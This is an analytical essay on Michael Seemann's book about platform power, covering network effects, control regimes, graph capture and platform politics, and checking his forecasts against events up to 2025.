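# Michael Seemann's "Die Macht der Plattformen" and its use in his analysis of AI companies

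## Origins of the book, its definition of a platform and its account of network effects

Michael Seemann's *Die Macht der Plattformen* (2021), in English "The Power of Platforms", is a German book about the influence of companies such as Google, Facebook, Apple and Uber. Seemann argues that the companies' money, market share, data and political reach, which commentators usually cite to explain this influence, are largely effects of what he calls platform power. This power consists of the attraction a widely used service has for people who do not yet use it and the operator's means of controlling what happens there. He also claims that the platform is a form of social organisation in its own right, alongside the market, the state and the firm.

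Seemann is a cultural and media scholar. He studied applied cultural science in Lüneburg and started the blog CTRL-Verlust in 2010, according to a biography by the analyst firm KuppingerCole. Online he goes by mspro, a name he made up at about fourteen, when his classmates were inventing graffiti tags. He writes Krasse Links, a weekly newsletter on politics and technology, according to the Goethe-Institut.

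### From lost control to platform power

The blog's title plays on a computer key and on *Kontrollverlust*, loss of control, the theme of Seemann's early work. Data that nobody knew existed spreads in ways nobody intended, and privacy, copyright and state secrecy become hard to uphold. The crowdfunded 2014 book *Das Neue Spiel* ("The New Game") turned this idea into strategic advice. *Digital Tailspin* (2015), a partial English translation, contrasts an Old Game of hierarchies and trust in state protection with a new one that rewards flexibility, openness and transparency. One of the book's ten rules is already "Platform control is power".

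In December 2016 the Bundestag, the German parliament, consulted Seemann as an expert on platform regulation. His written answers, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Interoperabilität und Neutralität von Plattformen“* (2016), outline much of his later theory, including its three kinds of platform. In them he also warns of what he calls the regulation paradox, in which a state that makes platforms enforce its laws gives them official tasks and so increases the power it meant to curb. He preferred support for open standards, and suggested letting outside firms design news feeds and offer them to Facebook users. In *What Is Platform Politics?* (2017), he reduced the argument to the formula that platform power is network power plus access control.

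The 2021 book, which was also his doctoral thesis at Tübingen, keeps the first term of that formula and widens the second, so that access becomes one of six means of control. Its running example is Napster, the music-sharing service that Shawn Fanning put online in June 1999. Within months, record companies lost control of their product, while Napster gained a new kind of control over how millions of strangers found each other's files. *Die Macht der Plattformen* tries to explain this gain, whereas the earlier books deal mostly with the loss of control.

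### What counts as a platform

Seemann writes that definitions have to be useful but don't have to be right, and he wants one that will serve engineers, economists and social scientists. Engineers had used the word "platform" for a set of standards on which others can build, such as the IBM PC. Economists, following a 2003 paper by Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, used it for a business that brings two groups together, as an app store does with developers and phone owners. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie objected in 2010 that technology companies like the word because it makes them look like neutral go-betweens. Seemann keeps the word anyway and goes back to its early modern sense, a raised and level piece of ground for cannon. The height gave the guns range, and the level surface let crews swap them without re-aiming. He looks for these two features, elevation and exchange,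 in every later use of the word.

Seemann then builds his own definition step by step. He starts from the theorist Nick Srnicek, who defines platforms, at the most general level, as digital infrastructures that let two or more groups interact. But people can interact without such infrastructure, Seemann argues, and a platform also helps them choose, for example by finding a nearby driver or a relevant website. He therefore replaces "interaction" with the selection of interactions. That wording still covers schools, public offices, prisons and hospitals, which also arrange who deals with whom, so he adds the word "unexpected" to exclude them. Their interactions have a set purpose and a foreseeable result, whereas a personal computer can run programs its maker never thought of. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet from an outside developer, became the reason many people bought an Apple II.

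A platform makes choosing easier by settling part of the choice in advance. A standard settles how people or devices can connect. Every iPhone offers programmers much the same interface, and every Facebook profile follows the same pattern. An algorithm settles with whom or what they connect, as when YouTube recommends videos like the ones a viewer enjoyed before. Seemann therefore combines standards and algorithms under a single term, preselection, and drops the word "digital" from his definition. Since anybody can publish an invented protocol, he asks whether his pizza dough would then be a platform too. He answers that it would not, because a preselection becomes a platform only once people rely on it in making their own choices. He therefore makes one last addition, the word "expected", a notion that also matters in his later theory of language. In his final definition, a platform is an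 expected preselection of potential connections that makes unexpected concrete connections more likely.

This definition covers far more than companies. Seemann lists internet protocols, power sockets, the DIN A4 paper size, Greenwich time, languages and customs. If both Facebook and the German language are platforms, it is unclear how much the term still distinguishes. It does exclude a standard that nobody uses. It separates platforms from schools and hospitals much less clearly, since pupils form unforeseen friendships at school, and an Uber ride is about as predictable as a visit to the dentist. The breadth is also hard to reconcile with the claim that platforms are a separate form alongside markets and states, because markets and states depend on languages, weights and measures, which are already platforms under this definition.

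The definition usefully isolates a trait that Facebook and the German language share, which is that each becomes more useful as more people take it up. They differ in control. Seemann had pointed out in 2017 that nobody can prevent him from learning Russian, but that Facebook could cut him off from his friends at any time.

### Two levels of control and three kinds of platform

Seemann's definition covers both potential and actual connections, and he identifies a level of control over each. Potential connections are the telephones plugged into a network, the registered members of a site or the devices that fit a socket. Whoever has Level I control over them defines the interface, admits or bars users, sets the terms of access and can alter how a search ranks its results. Whoever has Level II control can intervene in actual connections, for instance by forcing an advertisement on a user or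 blocking an exchange.

The line between Level I and Level II control is not always clear. In his first chapter, Seemann gives shadowbanning, where a service hides a user's posts from others without telling the user, as an example of Level II control. In the fourth chapter, where he divides the two levels into six "control regimes", he puts it under Level I.

Seemann sorts platforms by how much of each kind of control their structure allows. An interface platform fixes the shape of a connection point, such as a socket, a video cassette or the commands of an operating system, and its owner earns money by selling devices or licences. The owner has at most Level I control and can lose it, as IBM did. To attract outside programmers, IBM gave its personal computer of the early 1980s a layer between hardware and software, the BIOS, with easy-to-use interfaces. Programmers wrote a large amount of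 software for the computer, which attracted buyers, who in turn attracted more programmers.

A year after the launch, Compaq brought out a computer whose BIOS accepted the same commands. One team of its engineers had studied which inputs to IBM's BIOS led to which outputs and written a specification. A second team, which had never worked with IBM's system, built a new BIOS from the specification alone, so that Compaq could show it had infringed no copyright. Other manufacturers followed. The PC platform continued outside IBM's control, and IBM became one replaceable supplier among many. Microsoft benefited most, because it collected a licence fee on almost every machine, whoever made it.

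A protocol platform links independent systems, as HTTP, the protocol of the web, links any browser with any server. Nobody owns such a platform, so it allows hardly any Level I control and no Level II control, and it leaves little to sell except access, on which internet providers and browser makers compete. Microsoft came close to being an exception in the early 2000s, when its Internet Explorer had 96 per cent of the browser market and added its own functions to the web's standards, until the free Firefox browser broke its dominance.

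Service platforms, such as Facebook, Uber and Airbnb, make users register and process the data centrally. That gives them control at both levels and a much wider choice of business models. Twitter at first did without Level II control and let outsiders write the apps that many people used to read tweets. One start-up, UberMedia, bought enough of these apps to account for as much as 20 per cent of usage. This became a problem when Twitter began to sell advertising in 2010, because such apps could leave out the advertisements or show their own. Twitter bought a popular app that year, restricted the others from 2012 onwards and reported its first profit in 2017. Seemann concludes that openness generally helps a service grow but makes it harder for the service to earn money.

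Napster's control also caused it legal trouble. Its software listed the music files on each user's computer in a central, searchable index, while the files themselves passed directly between users. In court, Napster's lawyers relied on Sony's 1984 victory over Universal City Studios in a case about the Betamax video recorder, which buyers had used to copy films. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the comparison in July 2000 because Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it, whereas Napster could stop infringements. It could search its own index, where file names had to resemble song titles for users to find them, and its terms of use said it could shut users out. Although Patel was not applying a theory of platforms, her distinction closely fits Seemann's between interface platforms, whose makers give up most of their control at the sale, and service platforms, whose operators keep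 control from day to day.

### Counting connections

This control is useless if the service has no users, so Seemann puts network effects first in his account of power. A network effect exists when one person's behaviour changes how useful a service is to another. Theodore Vail, the head of the American telephone company AT&T, described the basic case in 1908, while he was fending off demands to break up his firm. He said the value of a telephone system depends on how many other people it can reach. Jeffrey Rohlfs pointed out in 1974 that hardly anyone wants to be the first to own a telephone, so a new network may have to give its service away until enough people have joined.

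Robert Metcalfe ran into this as a salesman. He had helped to invent Ethernet, a standard for connecting computers in the same building, and around 1980 his company 3Com was trying, without much success, to sell networks of three machines. He drew the costs as a straight line and the number of possible connections as a curve. Each of n members can connect to n − 1 others, and multiplying the two figures counts every connection twice, once from each end. The number of possible links is therefore n(n−1)/2. Three computers have 3 links, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Ten times the members, at roughly ten times the cost, bring 110 times the links. Small networks cost more than they are worth, and past a critical size the relation turns round. (Seemann calls the curve exponential in one place and quadratic in another. It is quadratic, which is a good deal slower: an exponential quantity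 would double with every fixed addition of members.)

The formula counts possible links. Metcalfe's law treats that count as a measure of value, and many investors in the late 1990s concluded that any growth would be profitable. Seemann partly blames this error for the crash that followed, though he does not estimate how much it contributed. His own account differs from this simple model in four ways.

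Many network effects are indirect, meaning that they run between groups that want different things. For example, more owners of video recorders attracted more cassette makers, whose cassettes in turn attracted more owners. Seemann uses this effect to explain why JVC's VHS format beat Sony's Betamax. Sony licensed its format and left other manufacturers to bear the cost and risk of production. JVC offered to produce on their behalf for a small fee, and so filled one side of the market first. This explanation is plausible, but there are others, including the longer playing time of early VHS cassettes. Seemann sets that one aside because Sony soon caught up, but Sony may still have been too late, since small early leads in such a market tend to grow.

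Network effects can also be negative. As Napster grew, abuse and threats spread through its chat and drove some users away. Seemann argues that one bad user can do more damage than many good users can offset.

A more damaging objection to Metcalfe is that network effects are mostly local. Facebook's Messenger and the Chinese service WeChat had similar numbers of users, but WeChat is of little use to someone who knows few people in China. OpenTable, which takes restaurant bookings, survived the crash partly because it signed up many diners and popular restaurants in one city before it moved to the next. If each of a hundred users cares about only ten others, and the interest is mutual, only 500 of the 4,950 possible links matter. The number of links that matter then grows in proportion to the number of users, not with its square.

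The last departure is that the useful participants need not be people. Seemann imagines an app store in which one developer has written every app. Phone owners would be just as well served, he argues, so the apps must be what attracts them. He counts Netflix, Disney+ and Spotify as platforms by the same reasoning. He had already told the Bundestag in 2016 that networked household devices would generate more network power than social media. The thought experiment proves less than he wants, because a lone developer could raise prices or withdraw everything overnight. An audience can also lead a developer to write for the iPhone, but it doesn't bring a film to Netflix unless someone pays for the film. The loop in which each side draws in the other depends on that money.

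### Free but not voluntary

Economists describe network effects without a concept of power. Seemann takes one from the legal scholar David Singh Grewal, whose *Network Power* (2008) deals with globalisation, understood as the worldwide spread of common standards. Grewal distinguishes three thresholds that a standard can cross. It is visible when people generally know of it, even if only as an alternative. It becomes unavoidable when refusing it puts people at a disadvantage, as when a person who stays off WhatsApp misses much of what friends and colleagues arrange there. It is universal when people no longer notice that it is a standard, as with paper sizes or the layout of a keyboard. People feel the pressure only in the middle stage. Seemann adds that the stages vary from group to group, so that Instagram may seem universal to a schoolgirl whose parents have barely heard of it.

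People adopt a standard for intrinsic reasons, such as the beauty of French or the features of an app, or for extrinsic ones, which come from the number of others who use it. Once a standard is widespread enough, the extrinsic reasons outweigh the intrinsic ones, and the most common standard beats the best one. Joining is still a rational decision, but it is harder to say whether it is a free one. Seemann repeats a thought experiment on this question that Grewal took from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Daisy is formally free to leave her desert town, but she does not stay voluntarily, because she would die in the desert. Wendy is forbidden to leave her fenced town, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to leave.

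Users of a dominant platform resemble Daisy in that no one forces them to stay, but they have no good alternative. The comparison illustrates the concept well, but it doesn't show how bad the alternative must be before a choice stops being voluntary. Missing a group chat is much less serious than dying of thirst. Seemann's own example, an artist who can do without Instagram only if already famous or resigned to obscurity, lies somewhere in between.

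The pressure also falls unevenly. Grewal calls an election a sovereign collective decision, in which an existing group settles a question by an agreed procedure. The adoption of a standard is an aggregated decision, made up of individual choices at different times, and the group forms only through those choices. The first users of WhatsApp chose under little pressure but added to the pressure on everyone after them, so the last to join have almost no choice or influence. Switching costs can also be uneven. When Britain began to adopt the metric system in 1965, the British paid for the change, and continental Europeans shared the benefit without paying.

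No individual wields this power, and it may not act on individuals either. Seemann draws here on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who argued in the early 1990s that societies of discipline, which train whole persons in schools, barracks and factories, were giving way to societies of control. Deleuze imagined a city where an electronic card opens each street or building only to certain people at certain hours. Rental scooters come close to this when riders cannot end a hire outside a permitted zone. This kind of control deals with what Deleuze called the dividual, a person taken as a bundle of traits, each shared with other people: age, taste in food, the apps on a phone, a route through the city. Such traits place a person in a target group or a user base, which is enough for advertising or a standard to work.

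On this reading, Napster wanted music-sharing dividuals. It avoided learning its users' real names because knowing them would only have exposed it in court. An early strategy paper, probably by its co-founder Sean Parker, proposed using the number of users and songs to push the record companies into a deal. Seemann concludes that societies of control take no interest in the individual. That seems right for the power that comes from the total number of users, but it fits less well with the power that Judge Patel found in Napster's terms of use. To shut someone out, a service has to pick a particular account, and the person behind it loses everything the account gave access to.

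## How platforms control access, capture networks and act politically

A platform operator can do more to its users than bar their accounts. Seemann counts six kinds of control, which together with network power make up what he calls platform power. He traces the word "control" to the French *contre-rôle*, a counter-register, and pictures a harbour inspector who compares a ship's cargo with a list. Control in his sense also includes the ability to act on a mismatch. A control regime consists of the explicit and implicit rules that shape what users can do or will probably do. An operator has one as soon as it is able to intervene, even if it never does.

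Even the strictest rules have no force on a platform that nobody uses. A ban hurts users only if they lose something by it, mostly access to the other users.

A standard can put people under pressure even if nobody controls it. In the early 1980s the internet's supporters presented it as a link between existing networks that would leave each of them unchanged. But every operator who wanted to be reachable had to adopt the Internet Protocol, and after that it made less and less sense to keep a rival protocol running. Seemann calls this kind of dominance infrastructure hegemony. The two parts of his rough formula for platform power, "network power plus control regimes", are therefore unequal. Control depends on network power, which can work without control, although nobody can then direct it.

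### Six control regimes

Three of the regimes work at Level I, on potential connections. The infrastructure regime consists of the standards and categories built into a system. ASCII, an American character set from the 1960s, has 128 characters and no umlauts. The system that translates domain names into internet addresses relied on ASCII, so for a long time Germans could not register a domain containing an "ö". Nobody intended to favour English, but each layer inherits the limits of the one beneath it.

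The access regime determines who gets onto the platform. Seemann takes the concept of access from Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso, who define it as the ability to benefit from a thing and contrast it with property, the right to benefit from it. Microsoft relied on property rights when it sold software licences, and could do little except take legal action when PC users swapped pirated copies. Apple controls access through its App Store, where outside developers have had to register since 2008 and where Apple tests their apps before releasing them.

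The query regime filters and ranks the possible connections. One example is SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines joined in 1972 and independent travel agents in 1976. In 1982 it emerged that American had been listing competitors' flights below its own. Its chief executive, Robert Crandall, told a congressional inquiry that this was legitimate because American had paid for the system. Seemann finds all three Level I regimes here, since competitors had to adopt American's record format, pay its fees and accept its ranking. He doubts that publishing the code of such systems would help much today, because when a program learns from examples, the bias may lie in the training data.

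The three Level II regimes mirror these and act on actual connections. The interface regime determines what users see and how their choices are laid out. Google once set advertisements apart from search results by colour and position, but by 2021 only a small label distinguished them. The connection regime lets an operator interrupt, block or force an exchange. Apple's iTunes Store interrupts the buyer's connection to a song until the buyer pays. The graph regime is a search through the connections users have already made. An advertiser might ask for men under 25 within ten kilometres of Hamburg who have liked at least two of ten computer-game pages. The connection regime then shows the advertisement to those men.

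Spotify shows how the regimes combine. Napster had stayed out of the exchange of files to limit its responsibility, so it had nothing to charge for. Daniel Ek, who had loved Napster as a schoolboy, built Spotify to control each stream. Because the company can refuse, interrupt or slow down a stream at any moment, it can require listeners to pay a monthly fee or sit through advertisements. With that income it could offer the record companies money for licences.

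Spotify was also subject to other companies' regimes. When it expanded to the United States in 2011, new listeners could register only with a Facebook account. Facebook gained a popular application and kept control of the interface through which Spotify reached its users. Most listeners now have a separate login. In 2020 Spotify joined Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, in a protest against the 30 per cent that Apple took from app sales, and Apple lowered the rate to 15 per cent for smaller developers. Seemann treats this as a case of what he calls killer-app hegemony, the leverage of an application that a platform can hardly do without. The same reasoning applies to Spotify's suppliers. A large record company would do more damage by withdrawing its catalogue than any number of listeners would by leaving, so controlling the stream does not give Spotify control over the music.

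### Capturing a graph

Seemann's regimes explain how a company governs a network of relations. He uses the concept of *Graphnahme*, or graph capture, to explain how the company acquires that network. He credits the word to the media scholar Christoph Engemann. It echoes *Landnahme*, the taking of land, a central term in Carl Schmitt's *Der Nomos der Erde* (1950). Seemann introduces Schmitt as a right-wing jurist with a Nazi past. Schmitt argued that all law goes back to conquest, because property and statutes can exist only after somebody has seized a territory. Seemann comes to Schmitt through the American theorist Benjamin Bratton, who had asked what would correspond to the taking of land in cloud computing. By analogy with Schmitt, Seemann argues that the capture of a graph founds the order of a platform as the taking of land founds the order of a state. He applied the idea to language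 models two years later, in *Die Graphnahme der Sprache* (2023).

A graph represents a network the way a map represents a territory. A company captures the graph when it gathers most of the network's connections in its own database, where it can search and interrupt them. The relations (friendships, musical tastes, daily journeys) have to exist already, because a platform can't make the connections it enables matter to anyone. The graph continues to grow after the company captures it.

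One weakness of the analogy with land is that two companies can hold the same graph, while two states cannot both fully occupy the same field. eBay still had its sellers after PayPal won them over. Capture brings lasting power only if something stops users from maintaining the same relations elsewhere. Seemann partly allows for this by making the strategic goal a graph monopoly, which is exclusive control over one kind of relation. He also points out that network effects can work in reverse. He thinks this is why Mark Zuckerberg paid so much for Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which were growing quickly and drew on the same social relations as Facebook.

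Horizontal strategies extend a platform's existing reach, often at a rival's expense. Vertical strategies establish control over a graph from a layer above it.

| Strategy | Direction | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Horizontal | Copies a platform's standards or functions so that users can do without the original | Instagram copies Snapchat's Stories |
| Displacement | Horizontal | Replaces a graph of nearly meaningless links with a sturdier one | Facebook overtakes Friendster and Myspace |
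| Transfer | Horizontal | Taps the graph of a similar platform | A PayPal bot writes to thousands of eBay sellers, posing as a bidder who can pay only with PayPal |
| Iteration | Vertical | Puts a new layer over scattered relations that nobody controls | WhatsApp matches the address books on people's phones |
| Integration | Vertical | Uses an existing position to absorb a developed but poorly protected graph | Google shows Yelp's information on restaurants in its own results |

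A company can also secure the layers above and below its main business, which Seemann calls vertical imperialism. Google owns the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, and both lead people to its search engine. Where it lacks such a layer, it has to pay. By Seemann's figures, Google paid Apple twelve billion dollars in 2019 to be the default search engine on the iPhone.

Seemann's most detailed example is Facebook's rise. Facebook succeeded even though Friendster and Myspace were already established in 2004 and, on the usual view of network effects, a latecomer had no chance. Friendster was full of fake accounts, and Myspace users who were not looking for musicians found few people they knew. Facebook began with separate sites for Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale, which gave students a feeling of privacy, and a real-name rule tied accounts to actual people. Before each launch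 it distributed flyers and won over influential students and fraternities, and it tried to sign up a whole campus before moving on. Student networks are unusually dense. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder, calculated for a statistics course that any two student contacts were on average two steps apart. Facebook then expanded from the elite universities to all American students, then to high schools and students abroad, and finally to everybody.

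Seemann writes that Facebook finally opened to everyone in 2010, but it did so in September 2006. By his own account, growth stalled in the spring of 2008, a year and a half after that opening, so capturing campus networks had not been enough to spread Facebook through the wider population. The company responded with a tool that encouraged members to upload their address books, from which it also compiled a hidden graph of people who had never joined.

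### Power as the other side's dependence

Seemann explains what a company can do with a captured graph by looking at single relationships rather than whole networks. He draws on the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in the 1960s that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or P(a|b) = D(b|a). Dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

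Seemann illustrates this with two children, A and B, who like playing together equally. A third child moves in nearby and befriends A, who now needs B less. B can respond by caring less about playing with A, finding another playmate, becoming a more attractive playmate by getting a new Lego set, or cutting off A's alternative by allying with the newcomer. Platforms host countless such relationships and profit from the dependence in each, but they also depend on people continuing those relationships there.

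German newspaper publishers, led by Axel Springer and the newspaper publishers' association, lobbied for a law that would oblige search engines to buy licences even for short excerpts. It took effect on 1 August 2013. Google invited the publishers to register to have their excerpts displayed for free, and listed those who declined with only a headline and a link. The publishers registered. The law let them charge for excerpts, but it gave them no alternative to Google, which supplied up to 30 per cent of a news site's visitors. Google depended on them far less, because they controlled only a tiny share of what people searched for.

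Seemann identifies two forms of politics in the case. In the politics of the bottleneck, an operator cuts or narrows a connection, or has the power to do so. In the politics of path decision, an early standard limits later choices. Website owners had been able to exclude search engines since 1994 with a small file called robots.txt, so Google could reply that anyone who felt robbed was free to leave.

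### Three kinds of platform politics

Domestic policy covers a platform's rules for its own users. In 2016 Espen Egil Hansen, editor of the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, tried to post a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack on Facebook. Facebook repeatedly removed it, and Hansen accused Zuckerberg of censorship in an open letter. The dispute reached Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, who allowed the picture, and newsworthiness became a ground for overriding the rules. Facebook and Twitter both later used that ground to justify leaving up posts by President Trump.

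Seemann compares this sort of rule to monarchy or dictatorship, since the company writes the laws and users only accept them. He grants that this acceptance gives the rules some legitimacy. Users can also force a change if they organise. For example, Facebook kept deleting mothers' breastfeeding photographs, and the mothers campaigned against this from 2007 and won in 2014.

A platform's foreign policy is its dealings with states. In the spring of 2020, Germany and France wanted coronavirus apps that would evaluate contacts between phones on a central server. The apps needed a Bluetooth function that Apple restricted. Apple and Google agreed on a joint interface that left the data on people's phones, and Apple refused to exempt the governments' apps from the restriction. Seemann concludes that both states implicitly recognised the companies' sovereignty. This fits Germany, which changed course,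 but France launched a centralised app that June anyway. Apple could not forbid the French app, although it could make it work less well, because France had to work around the Bluetooth restriction.

Seemann also uses Emerson's formula to explain his regulation paradox. When a platform checks uploads for copyright violations on a state's behalf, the state becomes more dependent on it. As evidence he cites 2018, when the European Union's data protection regulation took effect. Facebook's European advertising revenue rose by 40 per cent that year and Google's by 20 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the rest of the online market. These figures alone don't establish that the regulation caused the two companies to outgrow their competitors. That would require at least a comparison with growth rates from earlier years.

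For Seemann, security policy begins when somebody uses a platform to do measurable harm or a platform defends itself against such harm. In March 2015, a Chinese system that researchers named the Great Cannon attacked GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code. GitHub hosted tools for evading Chinese censorship, but blocking the site would have cut China's programmers off from their colleagues abroad. Many Chinese-language websites load advertisements from the search company Baidu. The system intercepted 1.75 per cent of the requests for these advertisements and sent back a script that made visitors' browsers flood GitHub with traffic without the visitors' knowledge. GitHub withstood the attack and made no changes.

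Platforms rarely start such conflicts. More often, states use the platforms, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe as "weaponized interdependence". A state with access to a central node can read other people's traffic or shut them out. In 2012 the EU, in agreement with the United States, largely excluded Iran's banks from SWIFT, the messaging system that international payments rely on.

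### How sovereign a platform is

Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Seemann, following Bratton, calls a platform sovereign if it can change its preselection of potential connections at any time and so disappoint people's expectations. For example, it may close an interface, rewrite its rules or expel a user. A company can be sovereign in one regime but not in another, and it can lose its sovereignty, as IBM did with the PC.

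Seemann reserves rule over territory and bodies for states, not platforms. Platforms grow out of many separate choices to join rather than a sovereign collective decision. He uses "cybersovereignty" for the case where a state's territory and the graphs of its population largely coincide. China comes closest to this, while the United States is far from it, although its companies run most of the dominant platforms.

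States can still sue a platform, ban it or break it up, and the book contains many examples of lawsuits and bans. India banned 59 Chinese apps in June 2020. Seemann describes Napster as sovereign in all its regimes, yet a court made it switch off its service in 2001. On Schmitt's understanding of sovereignty, Napster was not sovereign, because the court made the final decision. The power Seemann describes is closer to a landlord's discretion, which can be very wide but is still subject to the courts.

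Seemann's claim about dependence holds up better against the objection. When Russia tried to block the messenger Telegram, which had moved to Amazon's and Google's cloud services, it blocked so many of their IP addresses that unrelated websites and some cash machines stopped working. The European Court of Justice struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, but the data kept flowing. States can act against platforms, but they often harm their own citizens when they do.

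The regulation paradox does not cover break-ups. Separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook would not give any of the three a new public task. It would take captured graphs away from their owner, though users of each service would remain as dependent on it as before. Seemann observes that the companies tried to avoid antitrust proceedings by presenting themselves as outposts of the West against China, so they evidently did not feel sovereign enough to ignore the threat.

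### The political economy of the platform

The seventh chapter is about economics. Its three parts cover digital postcapitalism, digital hypercapitalism and the interregnum (a word for the time between two reigns), according to the table of contents published by the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The earlier chapters offer support for both postcapitalism and hypercapitalism. Service platforms can govern access without relying on property rights, and open-source programmers have repeatedly weakened a company's control over a standard without replacing it with another owner. On the other hand, Apple and Google could take 30 per cent of developers' revenue, a rate that Seemann considers arbitrary and a reflection of their power more than their costs. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of Facebook, openly recommends that businesses aim for monopoly.

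## How the book was received and how its forecasts fared, 2021 to 2026

*Die Macht der Plattformen* has drawn little published criticism, although it is easy to obtain. Seemann offers the e-book on his own website, and the bpb hosts the table of contents and part of the introduction. A complete open-licence edition is available as a free download from a research repository.

In 2022 Soziopolis, a German sociology website, published a review titled *Kontrollierte Verbindungen* ("Controlled Connections"). The title refers to Seemann's idea of power as control over who connects with whom. The podcast Future Histories devoted an episode to the book and introduced it as a thorough and overdue analysis of platform power. The show notes list Grewal, Bratton, Schmitt and Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist known for his theory of hegemony. They also refer listeners to an earlier two-part conversation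 with Bratton about "platforms of platforms". That topic is closer to the book's last pages, where Seemann proposes something similar for the world economy, than to its chapters on network effects.

The media scholar Martin Andree and the jurist Karl-Nikolaus Peifer cited the book in 2024 without taking up its theory. They cited it for the claim that platforms openly pursue monopoly, which does not depend on Seemann's own concepts. Peter Thiel's advice to investors and founders is more direct evidence for that claim.

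With a reception this thin, the epilogue is a better test of the theory, because Seemann uses it there to predict events.

### The ten forecasts

Seemann orders his forecasts from the near future to the distant future and warns that the later ones are more speculative. He gives hardly any dates, so most of the forecasts cannot be strictly disproved, though some outcomes would still count against them.

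| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Spotify absorbs most of podcasting | Podcasts stay spread over several services |
| 2. Google, Apple and Amazon fight over complete entertainment packages and marginalise Spotify | Spotify prospers on its own |
| 3. Regulation leaves platform power intact, and a second Trump term would force US platforms into exile, resistance, collaboration or closure | A law loosens a platform's control, or the companies find a fifth course |
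| 4. Feeds learn users' interests directly, which helps more Chinese services to spread | Friends' posts go on filling the feeds |
| 5. Platforms divide by ideology, and the large ones commit themselves more openly to human rights and anti-racism | The large ones retreat from such commitments |
| 6. The internet splits along national or regional lines for a time | Western states leave foreign platforms alone |
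| 7. Oil states turn unsold fuel into Bitcoin | Demand for oil collapses and they do not |
| 8. The online advertising bubble bursts, fairly quietly | Advertisers keep spending more |
| 9. The bubble in immaterial goods bursts | Customers and investors keep paying for restricted access |
| 10. Representative democracy organised by states comes to an end | Shared national publics recover |

The first two follow from a long analysis of Spotify, which Seemann uses to illustrate his theory. He found that Spotify had little power, because rivals offered the same music at about the same price and it could not shut anyone out of it. He concluded that the record companies set the price. In 2019 Spotify lost 186 million euros on revenue of 6.7 billion (Seemann gives both sums in dollars). He thought podcasts could give Spotify a graph of its own. It already handled about 20 per cent of podcast deliveries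 in Germany, against Apple's 45 per cent, and he expected it to take over most of the rest, much as social media had taken over from blogs.

Spotify retreated from this strategy. In February 2024, a new contract with Joe Rogan, its best-known podcaster, let his programme return to Apple and YouTube. A year later, YouTube reported a billion monthly podcast users. Podcast listening has moved towards large platforms, as Seemann expected, but no single company controls it.

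His second forecast was less accurate. He had inferred that Spotify could not hold its own against much richer rivals because it lacked an exclusive graph, but it did. When he wrote, Spotify was worth more than 50 billion dollars, a valuation he questioned. By the end of 2024 its audience had almost doubled, from 345 million to 675 million, and it had made its first annual profit, of 1.1 billion euros, after raising prices and cutting jobs. Competitors charged similar prices, so Seemann may still be right about who sets them. He had also advised Spotify to merge with Netflix, the games platform Steam or both. The closest it came was a 2025 agreement to show some of its video podcasts on Netflix.

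His account of TikTok has held up better. He argues that friendship was only ever a rough guide to what people want to see. TikTok suggests videos and adjusts its next suggestions to the user's reactions, so it doesn't need information about the user's friends. He thinks this is also how it reached the West, where few people had contacts on Chinese services. Western companies have since moved in the same direction. In November 2025 the American judge James Boasberg found that users spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content.

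Boasberg rejected the US government's attempt to make Facebook's parent company, Meta, give up Instagram and WhatsApp, partly because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for the same viewers. This finding supports the fourth forecast but weakens Seemann's account of Facebook's strength. If people mostly watch strangers' videos, a captured graph of friendships protects its owner much less than it did in 2010.

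TikTok also supplies the best evidence for the sixth forecast, though one forced sale falls far short of an internet divided into national sectors. Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok had failed by the time the book appeared, and Seemann was unsure whether Western democracies would accept the politics of the bottleneck as a normal tool. Congress did accept it in April 2024, passing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or leave the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a year later a new company, in which ByteDance kept less than a fifth, took over the American business. Seemann had asked why Europe, once the taboo was broken, should shut out Chinese platforms but not American ones. On data, Europe has so far done the opposite, making a third transfer agreement with the United States in 2023.

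#### Platforms under a second Trump presidency

Seemann wrote shortly after Trump's first term, when Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were still trying to suppress hatred and fascism, though not very thoroughly in his view. He asked what would happen if a despotic government in their home market took control of them. That condition has largely been met. The Berlin think tank SWP (2025) describes Trump's second term as an attempt to rebuild the American system of government along authoritarian lines, with loyalists heading the security agencies and growing pressure on the press and universities. It also cites Vice President J. D. Vance's statement that courts have no business controlling the president's "legitimate power".

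The large platforms offered little open resistance, and none chose exile or closure. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. It paid 25 million dollars to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts, and YouTube later paid 24.5 million in a similar case. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, at the Justice Department's request. Because Apple controls access to the iPhone, the government could quickly stop the app's distribution on it without first winning a court case.

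Collaboration is the closest of Seemann's four options, but he defines it as becoming an instrument of a fascist dictatorship. The companies in these cases stopped short of that. They bought favour and avoided trouble while courts were still ruling against the government. This fifth option, also the cheapest, is missing from Seemann's list.

The same events contradict half of the fifth forecast. Platforms did divide by ideology, but Seemann expected the radical right to leave and the large services to define themselves against it. Instead, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and readmitted many banned accounts, left-leaning users quit in large numbers, many of them for Bluesky. Seemann had thought of ideology mainly as a reason for users to switch platforms, but an owner can also change a platform's ideology even if its users stay.

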